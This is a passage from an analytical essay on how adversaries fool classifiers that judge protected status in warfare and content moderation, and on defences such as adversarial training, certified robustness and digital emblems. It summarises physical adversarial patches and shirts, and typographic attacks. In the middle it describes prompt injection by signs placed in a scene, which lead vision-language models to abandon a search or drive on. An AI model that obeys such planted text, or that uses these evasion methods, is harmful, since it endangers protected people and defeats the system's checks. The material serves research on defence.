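The 3D-printed turtle behind Kwik's story tested that belief. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 2017) had full access to InceptionV3, a widely used network that names the main object in a photograph. They chose the label "rifle" at random and searched for a surface pattern that would produce it on average across many simulated angles, distances, lighting conditions and printing errors, rather than in one picture. Then they printed the turtle and photographed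 it 100 times from different positions. The network labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16, and a turtle in 2. It labelled a print without the pattern correctly every time. A baseball patterned to be labelled an espresso was less effective, with 59 photographs labelled as espresso, 31 wrong in some other way and 10 correct.

When the network did not choose the target label, it often chose a related one, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle. A sentry gun looking for armed people might also fire in response to those labels. But the experiment covered only two objects and one network, whose design the researchers could inspect. It also used photographs of the objects themselves, while Kwik's figurines had to work on unfamiliar software while carried by people walking home. Making a pattern survive more kinds of variation also generally makes it more visible,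 which is a disadvantage for the adversary.

Adversarial patterns are harder to make work on cloth than on plastic because cloth wrinkles. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, printed a pattern on a T-shirt to make YOLOv2, an object detector, miss the wearer. They filmed the wearer walking with other people and counted the video frames in which the attack worked. It worked in 74% of frames when they added the pattern to the video by computer and in 57% when someone wore the printed shirt. Outdoors, the printed shirt worked in 47% of frames. An earlier pattern, designed for flat cardboard, worked in only 18% when printed on a shirt. The new shirt worked well within about 4 metres of the camera and 20 degrees of its line of sight, but beyond 7 metres the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. Hu, Huang and colleagues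 (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, addressed the limit on viewing angle by covering whole garments with a repeating texture.

A shirt like this is not a perfect example of either forgery or stripping. A soldier who wears it to escape a weapon is only camouflaged, because the software doesn't detect anyone. But if the software is used to check for bystanders before a strike, and an adversary has arranged for the bystanders to carry the pattern, the same failure counts as stripping.

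### How current detectors fare

Detectors have improved a great deal since YOLOv2, and some now take instructions in ordinary language. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness in the Edge VLM*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) tested six detectors and five small vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text and are compact enough to run on a vehicle or drone. With full access to each model, they optimized a separate patch against it and pasted the patch onto the middle of a person in each test picture. Because a patch can also cause a miss by covering the person up, they counted only pictures in which the model could still find the person behind a plain grey square of the same size.

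The patches defeated the detectors in 18% to 78% of these pictures and the vision-language models in 9% to 58%. These ranges overlap so much that the choice of model matters more than the choice between the two families. Even the best model, which failed in 9% of cases, failed in 43% with the same patch when the researchers reworded the request to find the person.

Some of the models returned no box when they failed, while others returned a well-formed box in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues consider the misplaced box more dangerous because the rest of the system can at least detect a missing one. That is true for a robot instructed to find a person whose presence is already established. But a weapon checking an area for civilians has no prior information that anyone is there, so it would treat a missing box as a sign that the area was empty.

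Old patterns do not seem to fool new models. The test pictures included people in garments designed to fool earlier detectors, and all eleven models found at least 95% of them before the researchers added a new patch. Older detectors are still vulnerable. In *PBCAT* (2025), a standard Faster R-CNN often missed people in adversarial clothing in both indoor and outdoor videos, although a specially trained version found them in most frames.

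### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that usually accompanies a category without defining it, such as the white paint and asphalt that went with medical vehicles in the first section. An adversary can exploit it without searching for a hidden pattern. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 95% of medical vehicles in the training pictures are white and only 5% of military ones are. White paint is 19 times as common among medical vehicles as among military ones. In a group of 100 medical and 900 military vehicles, the odds that a vehicle is medical are 1 to 9. If it is white, the odds rise to 19 to 9, a probability of about 68%. A classifier that learned only this cue would label any white truck medical at a threshold of 0.5, and it would give a grey ambulance a less than 1% probability of being medical.

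A classifier that relies on paint to recognize a protected category can work well within the training collection. The usual test on held-out pictures does not expose the weakness, because those pictures come from the same source and the paint predicts the category just as well there. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, a facade that looks convincing until someone visits an unusual spot. An adversary can create unusual cases deliberately, by adding the cue to something unprotected or by covering or removing it on something protected.

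### Written words in the scene

Text can also be a shortcut, and it is the easiest one to add. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) took 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock next to the word "taxi". Each model had to label the photograph with either the object or the word. For comparison, the models also labeled the same photographs with the writing covered up.

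The note lowered the accuracy of 99 models that match pictures with captions by 26 percentage points on average. One fell from 98% to 37%. Guessing between the two answers would give 50%, so this model gave the note's answer more often than the correct one. Large conversational models did better. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, fell from 99.5% to 96.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, fell from 99.3% to 91.1%. A bigger language component seems to help. Two versions of LLaVA process images with the same component, but with the note present, the version with 13 billion weights scored 58% and the one with 34 billion scored 85%.

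Training data also made a large difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compared copies of one network that differed only in the collection of captioned pictures used to train them, and their accuracy with the note present ranged from 68% to 92%. A likely reason is that some collections contain more pictures whose captions repeat words visible in the picture. Such captions are common on the internet, and a network can easily predict them by reading the words.

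An exemption classifier has to take writing into account, because people rely on marks such as "Ambulance" on the side of a van or a clinical caption. But it can be fooled if it gives a word more weight than everything else in the picture. It may then treat a rocket launcher as protected because of a sign reading "field hospital", or a clinic as unprotected because of a planted sign reading "ammunition".

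Writing can also give an order instead of a label. *CHAI* (2025) describes a police drone searching for a getaway car and a suspect who holds up a sign with different instructions. If the model controlling the drone treats the sign as a command, it may give up the search. The suspect would then be spared without anyone claiming protected status. The paper also describes a sign reading "Proceed" that could make a driving model drive on when it should have stopped. Such signs do not always work, and their success did not depend on the wording alone.

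Planted text is also less effective when it is small or viewed from the side. In simulated city scenes, *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how often such text misdirected models from 2024. With large text facing the camera, the rate was 72% for a Claude model and 98% for a Gemini model. Shrinking the text to about two-fifths of that size cut the rates to 0% and 22%, and viewing the large text from 60 degrees to the side cut them to 18% and 52%. A model that reads small and slanted text more reliably could be misdirected more often, because it would be able to read planted text in more situations.

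| Mechanism | Forgery | Stripping | What the adversary needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized change to a digital picture | A pornographic image scores as clinical | A health leaflet scores as pornography | Control of the file, and access to the model or a similar one |
| Patterned object or patch | Sunglasses make soldiers score as aid workers | A figurine makes a villager score as armed | An object in view, and access to the model or a similar one |
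| Shortcut | A white military truck scores as medical | A surgical video scores as indecent once someone crops out the operating theatre | A good guess at the cue |
| Written text | A sign or caption names a protected use | A planted sign names a military use | A model that reads text, and a place to put it |

### How much the adversary must know

The strongest results above come from researchers who could inspect the model they were attacking. Real adversaries seldom can, so they build the attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the real target. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) makes the usual assumption that the adversary designs the patch with full knowledge of one model that detects people, then uses it against detectors they know nothing about.

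Attacks can transfer between models because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights, and a change to the input need only push in roughly the right direction. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of digits to fool a deep network, then gave them to a much simpler classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A forger needs this agreement if the system has many labels, because only "medical" or "aid worker" will work. An attacker who wants to strip a protected label may succeed with almost any other label. If the only labels are "protected" and "not protected", both attackers need one specific wrong label, so their tasks are equally demanding in this respect.

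Physical patterns have transferred less well. The T-shirt designs that Xu and colleagues made for one detector fooled another in only 10% to 13% of frames, even when added by computer. More recent methods have transferred better. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an adversary who sees only a detector's output, and reports that its attack was more successful than earlier ones across several detectors.

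An adversary must rely on transfer more in some settings than in others. A platform user quickly learns whether a post has stayed up and can try another version. A soldier gets few trials and cannot see the label the enemy's system produces. But a military that adapts an openly available detector, like the one Devitt and colleagues ran on video of a field hospital, gives its enemy a close substitute to practise on.

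### Whether attacks survive outside the laboratory

Many of these attacks weaken in the physical world. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, made patches for five objects, including a car and a stop sign. The patches reduced the detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66 when added digitally, but only to 0.90 when printed on an industrial machine and photographed from half a metre away. The printer had not reproduced the colours exactly, and camera noise changed the picture from one moment to the next.

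Tests on commercial products gave similar results, with an important exception. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported altered signs that consistently fooled one car's sign reader on real roads. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from four popular car models, using published attacks built on other software. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute model and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Yet some attacks succeeded every time against one function of a particular car. An adversary who can buy and test that car will use one of those attacks, so the average is a poor measure of the danger to it.

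The rate was low partly because these cars, once they detect a sign, remember it until they have passed it. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas a fake sign has to be detected only once. Suppose a car gets ten independent looks. An attack that hides the sign on 90% of looks hides it on all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A fake that works on just 10% of looks is detected at least once 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An exemption classifier that remembers every "protected" verdict would likewise make protected status hard to remove and easy to fake. Remembering every "hostile" verdict instead would have the opposite effect.

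Some patches remain effective when printed. In *ARMOR* (2026), a study of detecting vehicles from the air, a printed patch was nearly as effective as a digital one and reduced an undefended model's confidence to 0.01. Biton and colleagues got poor results with two older attacks at their default settings, so their findings are better evidence about careless adversaries than about patient ones.

A person watching the same scene might catch the error. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) took the title of *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* from a network that made this mistake after researchers slightly altered pictures of buses. They argue that no human operator would have made it, and that human control can therefore act as a fail-safe. The argument works for turtles and buses if the operator looks at the picture and not just the label. Human control helps much less against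 a white truck with "ambulance" painted on its side, because the truck could fool the operator too.

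## Training a classifier to resist forged and stripped marks

Training a classifier on altered pictures usually makes it harder to fool, but does not guarantee that it will resist alterations left out of the training. A designer can also restrict the classifier's computations so that some alterations provably cannot change its answer. These restrictions tend to reduce accuracy, and they protect only against the kinds of alteration the designer anticipated.

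### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, a measure of how far each picture's score is from its correct label. Adversarial training adds an opponent. For each picture x with label y, the procedure first searches for the small change δ that makes the loss L as large as possible. It then adjusts the weights, written θ, to reduce the loss on the changed picture:

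min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. An altered truck keeps the label "military" and an altered ambulance keeps the label "medical", so the same procedure works against both forgery and stripping.

In the previous section's weighted sum, tiny changes to every pixel could raise a military truck's score from −0.5 to +0.5. Adversarial training uses the altered score of +0.5 and adjusts the weights until the altered truck stays below zero. It can do this by shrinking weights that have little to do with the label. If the average weight falls from 0.01 to 0.002, the same changes add only 0.2, and the truck can't score above −0.3.

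For a weighted sum, a formula gives the worst possible change. For a deep network, the procedure has to search for it in small steps, each raising the loss a little. Several of the training methods compared in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) take ten steps, so each weight update needs roughly eleven rounds of calculation instead of one. The search can also miss the worst change. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the procedure therefore minimizes only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, and that the finished model comes with no guarantee.

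Complexity theory suggests that defenders will trail attackers. An attacker must find one change that fools a given network, while a defender must find weights for which no change works. Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that attacking a common type of network is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Finding robust weights, even for a single picture, belongs to a class of problems that theorists conjecture to be harder. The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that training on real pictures must fail.

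Adversarial training makes classifiers much better at resisting attacks but lowers their accuracy on unaltered images. Researchers usually measure both effects on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and let the attacker change every colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of the range. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 adversarially trained models. The most robust one on this test labelled 93.6% of unaltered pictures and 75.28% of attacked ones correctly. The best ordinary model labels 99.5% of unaltered pictures correctly, and the average robust model on this test trailed it by 12 points. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.6 points. In an exemption classifier, such a loss would mean more mistakes about real ambulances and trucks when nobody is attacking.

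More computing power is unlikely to close the gap soon. Brau and colleagues describe a model that reached 74% accuracy under attack after training on 300 million computer-generated pictures, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. According to a trend fitted to such models, reaching the expected ceiling of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many.

The larger weakness is against manipulations that the training did not include. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) explains that training on one type of attack improves robustness against that type, while training on many brings trade-offs between them and takes a lot of computation. A classifier trained on faint changes to every pixel may still fail against a patch, a sign or a coat of paint. Developers can add those to the training. The detector in *PBCAT* that found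 most people in adversarial clothing was trained this way, but a forger can still try a manipulation that the training left out.

Published figures also tend to overstate robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that two researchers re-tested more than 50 defended models with a stronger set of attacks and found that most of the models' robustness figures were more than 10 percentage points too high. Even a model that withstands artificial corruptions may perform poorly outdoors. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) cites evidence that, for models trained from scratch, robustness to artificial corruptions is only weakly correlated with robustness to natural changes in the pictures.

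### Weighting the errors that matter

Standard adversarial training treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose a system labels vehicles as ambulances, civilian vans, military trucks or tanks, and spares the first two. Confusing an ambulance with a van then does no harm. A cost-sensitive method starts from a table of the harm done by each confusion. Calling an ambulance a van is assigned zero, calling it a truck is assigned D, the harm of a false denial, and calling a truck an ambulance is assigned G, the harm of a false grant. Training then multiplies each loss by the assigned harm, which concentrates the adjustments on the harmful confusions. If D is much larger than G, the classifier will lean towards sparing vehicles, which also makes it easier to fool with forged marks.

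Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, applied the idea to guarantees. Randomized smoothing can wrap around any classifier. It makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes a majority vote. An alteration that is small compared with the noise can shift the vote only slightly. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the leading label wins a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up wins p₂, then no alteration shorter than

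R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the winner. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The length of an alteration is its Euclidean norm, found by squaring the change to each pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 84% of the noisy copies as an ambulance, 14% as a civilian van and 2% as a military truck. The ordinary radius is based on comparing the ambulance with the runner-up, the van, and is about 0.52. Mistaking the ambulance for a van is harmless, so the cost-sensitive radius can be based on comparing the ambulance with the truck instead, which makes it about 0.76. Xin and colleagues also train the classifier to enlarge the cost-sensitive radius, and report that this does not compromise its accuracy.

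Smoothing typically needs thousands of noisy copies of each input, and its certificates hold with high probability rather than certainty. Heavy noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it can also obscure a small red cross. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) uses different amounts of noise for different pixels, and at large radii it certified up to 182.6% more pictures than earlier methods. The guarantee tolerates less change where there is less noise, so it would be weakest around an emblem if a developer kept the noise low there to keep the emblem legible.

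### Monotone classifiers

More than twenty years ago, researchers showed that spammers could get past a filter by adding enough words typical of legitimate mail to outweigh the incriminating ones. If a classifier adds up evidence in the same way, a red cross painted on a rocket launcher can help outweigh the signs that it is a weapon. Suppose launch tubes add 3 to a threat score, while a red cross and a humanitarian radio beacon each subtract 2. A launcher with both marks scores −1, and the system does not target it.

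In a monotone classifier, no added feature can lower the threat score. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, built one to detect malicious Android apps. It converts each feature of an app, such as a permission the app requests, into a list of numbers. For each position in the list, it keeps only the highest value found among all the features, and it combines these maxima using weights that cannot be negative. A new feature can raise a maximum or leave it alone. So for any set of features S and any additions A,

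score(S with A) ≥ score(S)

Herzog and colleagues tested the detector with five attack strategies, one of which had full knowledge of the detector. Each could add up to 100 fragments of harmless code to a malicious app, but none made the detector miss an app it had caught before the additions. They left out attacks that remove or disguise features, and the guarantee doesn't cover such attacks, so it wouldn't apply to a crew that hides its launch tubes under a tarpaulin.

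A monotone classifier cannot count reassuring features as evidence that an item is harmless. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that this restriction cut an earlier malware detector's detection rate over time by 13%. Herzog and colleagues largely avoided this loss, but their apps suited the method because malware usually contains suspicious features. They write that if harmful items differed from harmless ones only by lacking reassuring features, a monotone classifier could not flag the harmful items without also flagging the harmless ones.

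Exemption classifiers often face that situation. An ambulance and an army van of the same model may differ only in the cross, the beacon and the registration. A breast-examination leaflet may differ from an indecent picture mainly in its caption. A monotone classifier would have to treat each pair alike. It would also misclassify protected places that contain something alarming. A field hospital may hold rifles taken from patients, and its red cross helps explain why they are there, but a monotone score cannot take that into account.

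Monotonicity also helps an adversary who wants to strip protection. Kwik's turtle figurine adds evidence that a villager is carrying a rifle, and in a monotone system nothing else about the villager could lower the score.

A monotone classifier could have a more limited use, as a veto on an ordinary classifier's finding that a vehicle is protected. The ordinary classifier would weigh the marks, and the monotone one would look only for things that no protected vehicle carries, such as launch tubes. Adding a red cross could not then cancel the launch tubes. Given the warning rule for hospitals, a veto should send the case to a person and not release a weapon.

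The choice of features matters at least as much as the monotone rule, which is useless if an attacker can lower the features themselves. A detector that measures what share of a file each byte makes up is vulnerable, because padding the file lowers the shares. For vehicles, hanging white sheets over a truck lowers the share of its surface in camouflage paint, but does not reduce the number of gun barrels in view. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, compared detectors of Windows malware that relied on different features. They ran eight attacks against each detector on 200 malicious files that it had caught:

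| Detector | Features | Chance of ranking a malicious file above a harmless one | Files that no attack could disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (a vote among many decision trees) | Thousands of standard features | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | Thousands of standard features | 97.6% | About 95% |
| Random forest | Only those that known attacks could not lower | 95.2% | 100% |
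| Random forest | 40 chosen by hand as hard to alter | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Monotone decision trees | The same 40 | 76.2% | 100% |

With the 40 hand-picked features, the monotone rule added 1.5 points of robustness but lowered ranking accuracy by more than 18 points. An ordinary classifier that uses features an adversary can't easily change seems the better choice here, though the percentages in the last column apply only to the eight attacks tested. Choosing such features takes an expert who knows what attackers can do, as Gimenez and colleagues acknowledge.

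### Certifying one class

Spammers want spam to pass as legitimate mail, and have no reason to make legitimate mail look like spam. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) presents a classifier for such one-sided attacks. The designer chooses one of its two classes as the sensitive class. Whenever the classifier puts an input in that class, it can compute a radius within which no alteration will move the input out. Unlike a monotone classifier's guarantee, this one covers changes to existing features as well as additions.

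The classifier uses a feature map φ to turn the input x into a list of features, then a function g to turn the features into a score. A positive score means that the classifier assigns x to the sensitive class. The map must have a known Lipschitz constant, Lip(φ), which is the most that the features can change per unit of change in the input. The function g must be convex, which means that its graph never dips below any of its tangents. A network is convex if it uses a suitable activation function and all its weights are non-negative, except those that act directly on the features.

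The certified radius is

r(x) = g(φ(x)) / (Lip(φ) × ‖∇g(φ(x))‖\*)

The gradient ∇g lists how sensitive the score is to each feature. Its dual norm, marked with the star, is the fastest rate at which the tangent can fall per unit of change in the features. For Euclidean distances, the dual norm is the ordinary length of the gradient. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, it is the sum of the absolute sensitivities, which also determined how far an adversary could shift the linear classifier in the previous section.

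Convexity is what makes the formula valid. After an alteration δ, the true score is at least as high as the tangent predicts:

g(φ(x + δ)) ≥ g(φ(x)) − ‖∇g(φ(x))‖\* × Lip(φ) × ‖δ‖

The right-hand side stays positive as long as δ is smaller than r(x), so the altered picture stays in the sensitive class. Unlike the score of an ordinary deep network, a convex score can't fall below its tangent, however far the altered picture is from the original.

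Suppose the score is 2.0, the Lipschitz constant is √2 and the gradient has a dual norm of 4. Then the radius is 2.0 / (√2 × 4), or about 0.35. An alteration of length 0.35 can lower the score by at most 0.35 × √2 × 4 = 1.98, so the score stays at or above 0.02. Halving the score or doubling the gradient would halve the radius.

The √2 comes from the map that Pfrommer and colleagues used for colour photographs. It lists each pixel value's difference from the average, then lists the same differences again without their signs. Changing a pixel value therefore changes up to two features, each by at most the same amount, so the total change can grow by a factor of at most √(1² + 1²) = √2. The extra features let the classifier draw more complicated boundaries.

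The certificate works in only one direction because a tangent limits how far a convex score can fall, but not how far it can rise. For a one-dimensional example, let the score be z² − 1, so that the sensitive class is everything more than 1 away from zero. At z = 2, the score is 3 and the slope is 4, which gives a radius of 0.75. The real distance to the boundary is 1, so the certificate is valid but conservative. At z = 0, the score is −1 and the slope is zero, so the tangent never reaches zero, even though moving by just over 1 changes the class.

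Designers can shift the balance between the two classes by adding a constant τ to the score. Raising τ puts more inputs in the sensitive class and gives them larger certified radii, but lowers accuracy on the other class. Pfrommer and colleagues plot the results as a surface, Γ(r, τ), whose height is the share of sensitive examples that the classifier labels correctly and certifies at radius r. If Γ(0.35, τ) were 0.6, 60% of sensitive examples would keep the correct label under any alteration smaller than 0.35. As τ grows without limit, so does every input's certified radius, and the classifier mislabels every example of the other class.

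On four two-class tasks, including digits, clothing and malware, the certificates matched or beat those of rival methods when the size of an alteration was the sum of its changes, and were comparable under other measures. Certifying a picture of a cat or dog took about 0.002 seconds, compared with nearly 6 seconds for randomized smoothing. For malware, where each input value stands for a byte of the file, the radius can be read as the number of bytes someone could rewrite without hiding the file from the classifier. Pfrommer and colleagues doubt that this has much immediate practical use, because merely reordering unrelated instructions can change many bytes.

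### Two dangers, one certificate

Adversaries can attack an exemption classifier by forging protected marks or stripping them. Resisting forgery requires certificates on the unprotected class, so that a military truck stays "unprotected" after small alterations, while resisting stripping requires them on the protected class, so that an ambulance stays "protected". A feature-convex network certifies only one class, so it suits spam filtering but would defend a red cross classifier against only one of these attacks.

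A developer could train two such networks, one with "protected" as the sensitive class and the other with "unprotected", and let the system act on its own only when they agree. If both label a truck unprotected, a forger who stays within the certified radius may fool the network that certifies ambulances, but can't fool the one that certifies trucks. At worst, the networks disagree and the case goes to a person. The same reasoning applies when someone tries to strip the marks from an ambulance that both networks label protected. Pfrommer and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and an adversary might use it to overwhelm the reviewers with disagreements.

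Other methods certify every class at once. Lipschitz-bounded networks, the subject of the tutorial by Brau and colleagues, limit how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. Multiplying the layers' limits gives a limit, L, for the whole network. Dividing the gap between the two highest scores by √2 × L gives a certified radius in Euclidean distance, whichever label scored highest. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such networks up to two billion weights. The table lists its best results beside those of the most robust adversarially trained model in Bunzel's review. ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

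| Training and test pictures | Largest alteration | Correct without alteration | Correct despite alteration | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 for every colour value | 93.6% | 75.3% | No |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | Total length 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Yes |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | Total length 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Yes |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | Total length 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Yes |
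| LipNeXt, ImageNet | Total length 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Yes |

The certified 81.7% allows for much smaller alterations than the uncertified 75.3%, so the higher figure is not necessarily better. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a total length of about 1.74, about twelve times the certified limit of 36/255.

### Why a small radius says little about paint

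Turning one black pixel white changes three colour values by the full range. The length of that change is √3, or about 1.73, which is more than the largest certified radius in the table. If a truck fills 100 by 100 pixels and a new coat of paint changes each of its colour values by half the range, the length is 0.5 × √30,000, or about 87. A cloud that darkens a typical ImageNet picture by 5% of the range produces a change of about 19. The classifier may still give the right answer in all these cases, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

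Gimenez and colleagues make the same objection to small-radius guarantees for malware. An attacker doesn't care how much a malicious file changes as long as it still works. Likewise, a repainted truck can carry as many soldiers as before. These guarantees fit better when the adversary needs the picture to look the same to people, as when someone uploads indecent images faintly altered to get past a filter. Even then, the uploader might accept a visible border or sticker.

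A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable. Brau and colleagues stress that a model that is confidently wrong about an input will remain confidently wrong within the certified radius. The forged convoy in the first section could have received a large certified radius for the label "medical".

Certificates can also be false because of errors in the software that issues them. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one widely used method, which found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of test digits at a radius within which adversarial examples existed. They also know of no transformer, the design behind current language models, with certified radii comparable to those of older image networks.

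### Training data for rare protected cases

Suppose a training set has pictures of 100,000 vehicles, 40 of which are ambulances without emblems. A classifier that misclassifies only those 40 is right 99.96% of the time, so ordinary training does little to improve its accuracy on them. One remedy is to give rare examples more weight in the loss. Herzog and colleagues did this with malware, which made up roughly a tenth of their apps. If each unmarked ambulance counts a hundred times, the 40 pictures affect the loss as much as 4,000 would, but they still show only 40 vehicles, and the network may memorize them.

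Generated pictures can supply more variety. A LipNeXt network with 256 million weights rose from 73.2% to 79.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, at a radius of 36/255, when generated pictures were added to its training data. The gains diminish, since each doubling of the training set adds only about 5%, according to research that Brau and colleagues cite. A picture generator also learns from existing photographs, so if nearly all the ambulances in them are white, it is likely to produce more white ambulances.

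Edited pairs break such a shortcut more directly. If the developer adds recoloured copies until half of the medical vehicles and half of the military ones are white, paint no longer predicts the label, so training doesn't reinforce its use. The developer can also remove the emblem from copies of some ambulance images and keep the label "medical".

No training set can prepare a classifier for every new case. In the study by Herzog and colleagues, 85% of the distinct features that appeared during testing had never occurred in the training year. Each month, the researchers therefore took the 400 apps the detector was least certain about, labeled them correctly as a human analyst would, and trained it further. A military could do the same with doubtful vehicles, and a platform with doubtful posts. The method would miss a forgery good enough for the classifier to misclassify it with confidence.

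Training also cannot teach a classifier to find evidence that a picture doesn't contain. If 90 real ambulances and 10 perfect copies look identical on camera, the best estimate a classifier can give for each vehicle is a 0.9 probability that it is real, whatever the training method.

### Combining sensors

A copy that is perfect to a camera may still give itself away to another instrument. An infrared sensor might pick up the heat of a heavier engine, and a radio receiver might find no humanitarian beacon. Suppose, with invented figures, that a camera, an infrared sensor and a radio receiver recognize 90%, 80% and 80% of real ambulances, and that forgeries fool them 40%, 20% and 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the result depends on how many of them must accept a vehicle before the system spares it:

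| Sensors that must accept the vehicle | Real ambulances spared | Forgeries spared |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 57.6% | 0.8% |
| At least two | 92.8% | 12.4% |
| At least one | 99.6% | 56.8% |

Requiring all three sensors to agree nearly eliminates successful forgery, but an adversary can then strip protection by defeating only one of them, for instance by jamming the beacon. Requiring two is a reasonable compromise in this example because, compared with using the camera alone, it spares more real ambulances and fewer than a third as many forged ones.

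These figures assume that the sensors' errors are independent, and a deliberate adversary works to remove that independence. Someone who repaints a truck may also fit a beacon and muffle the engine, so vehicles that fool one sensor will tend to fool the others. A second camera that feeds a similar network adds little, because an attack on one network often works on the other. Sensors help most when they measure different physical properties and at least one of those properties is hard to fake. A red cross can be faked with a tin of paint, and a beacon that only broadcasts a public code is nearly as easy to copy.

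## Authenticating protected status: the digital emblem

Anyone can copy a painted red cross, and an attacker's sensors can easily miss a real one. A radio signal can reach weapons that do not detect paint, but a mark also needs authentication to guard against copies. The digital emblem is the most developed attempt to provide this, and it uses the same kind of signatures that secure websites.

### Hospitals struck by mistake

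In 2015 American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen has struck hospitals there several times. According to Devitt and colleagues, these hospitals had reported their locations and displayed a red crescent, yet the attackers mistook them for military targets. The hospitals were also on a No Strike List, a register of places that forces must not attack. But the Kunduz attack and most of those in Yemen came from dynamic targeting, in which forces choose a target at short notice and have little time to consult a list.

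A marking on the roof is a poor substitute for the list, because many modern militaries use infrared sensors, which register heat instead of colour. If a red crescent and the white around it are equally warm, they look almost the same.

Even militaries that reviewed the legality of every strike, such as the coalition against Islamic State, harmed many civilians. Devitt and colleagues cite an analysis of over 2,000 incidents. Commanders had sometimes knowingly accepted the harm, but human error was far more common. Often, someone had linked intelligence to the wrong person or place, or had mistaken innocent behaviour for hostile intent. Better marks would prevent only some of these errors. A crew that receives a hospital's signal is less likely to mistake the building for a barracks, but marks would not protect a farmer whose digging looks like mine-laying, because he sends no signal.

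D'Cunha and Vignati recall in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* that by the 1970s the ICRC thought effective protection could no longer depend on a visual emblem alone. Additional Protocol I therefore provided for light and radio signals, which some medical ships and aircraft use today.

### Beacons, tags and messages

*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) proposes marking hospitals with several kinds of signal, so that a missile launched from far away can detect them without human help. A transmitter at the hospital emits a radar signal. The missile finds its own position by GPS, uses the radar signal to locate the transmitter, and checks a database for a protected facility registered there. It then sends a radio query to the hospital, where a chip called an RFID tag replies with a stored identification number. The missile must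 break off its attack when it receives the reply.

The database makes this harder to forge than an ordinary beacon, since a truck with a copied transmitter would be in the wrong place. But each additional step gives an adversary something to block. Jamming the radar signal would leave the hospital unmarked, and a missile that cannot reach the database has to refer the case to a person. The last step also leaves little time. Hinck and colleagues give RFID a range of a few metres to about 2 kilometres, and a missile flying at 250 metres per second covers 2 kilometres in eight seconds.

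People on the move cannot carry a radar transmitter, so Hinck and colleagues suggest tagging every handheld weapon in the world instead. An attacking system would treat anyone not carrying a tagged weapon as protected. Fighters could then gain protection by removing the tags from their weapons, and would have good reason to, because an enemy could also use the tags to find them.

The proposal relies on a classifier to recognize wounded and surrendering people. The classifier would learn to judge posture from thermal and ordinary drone footage, including how to tell a wounded soldier on the ground from one lying in ambush. Hinck and colleagues describe how to build such a classifier but do not test one. They also warn that misuse of an invisible signal would be hard to discover. A drone might spare a target because of the signal and never report it, so its owners would have no reason to check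 whether the signal was justified.

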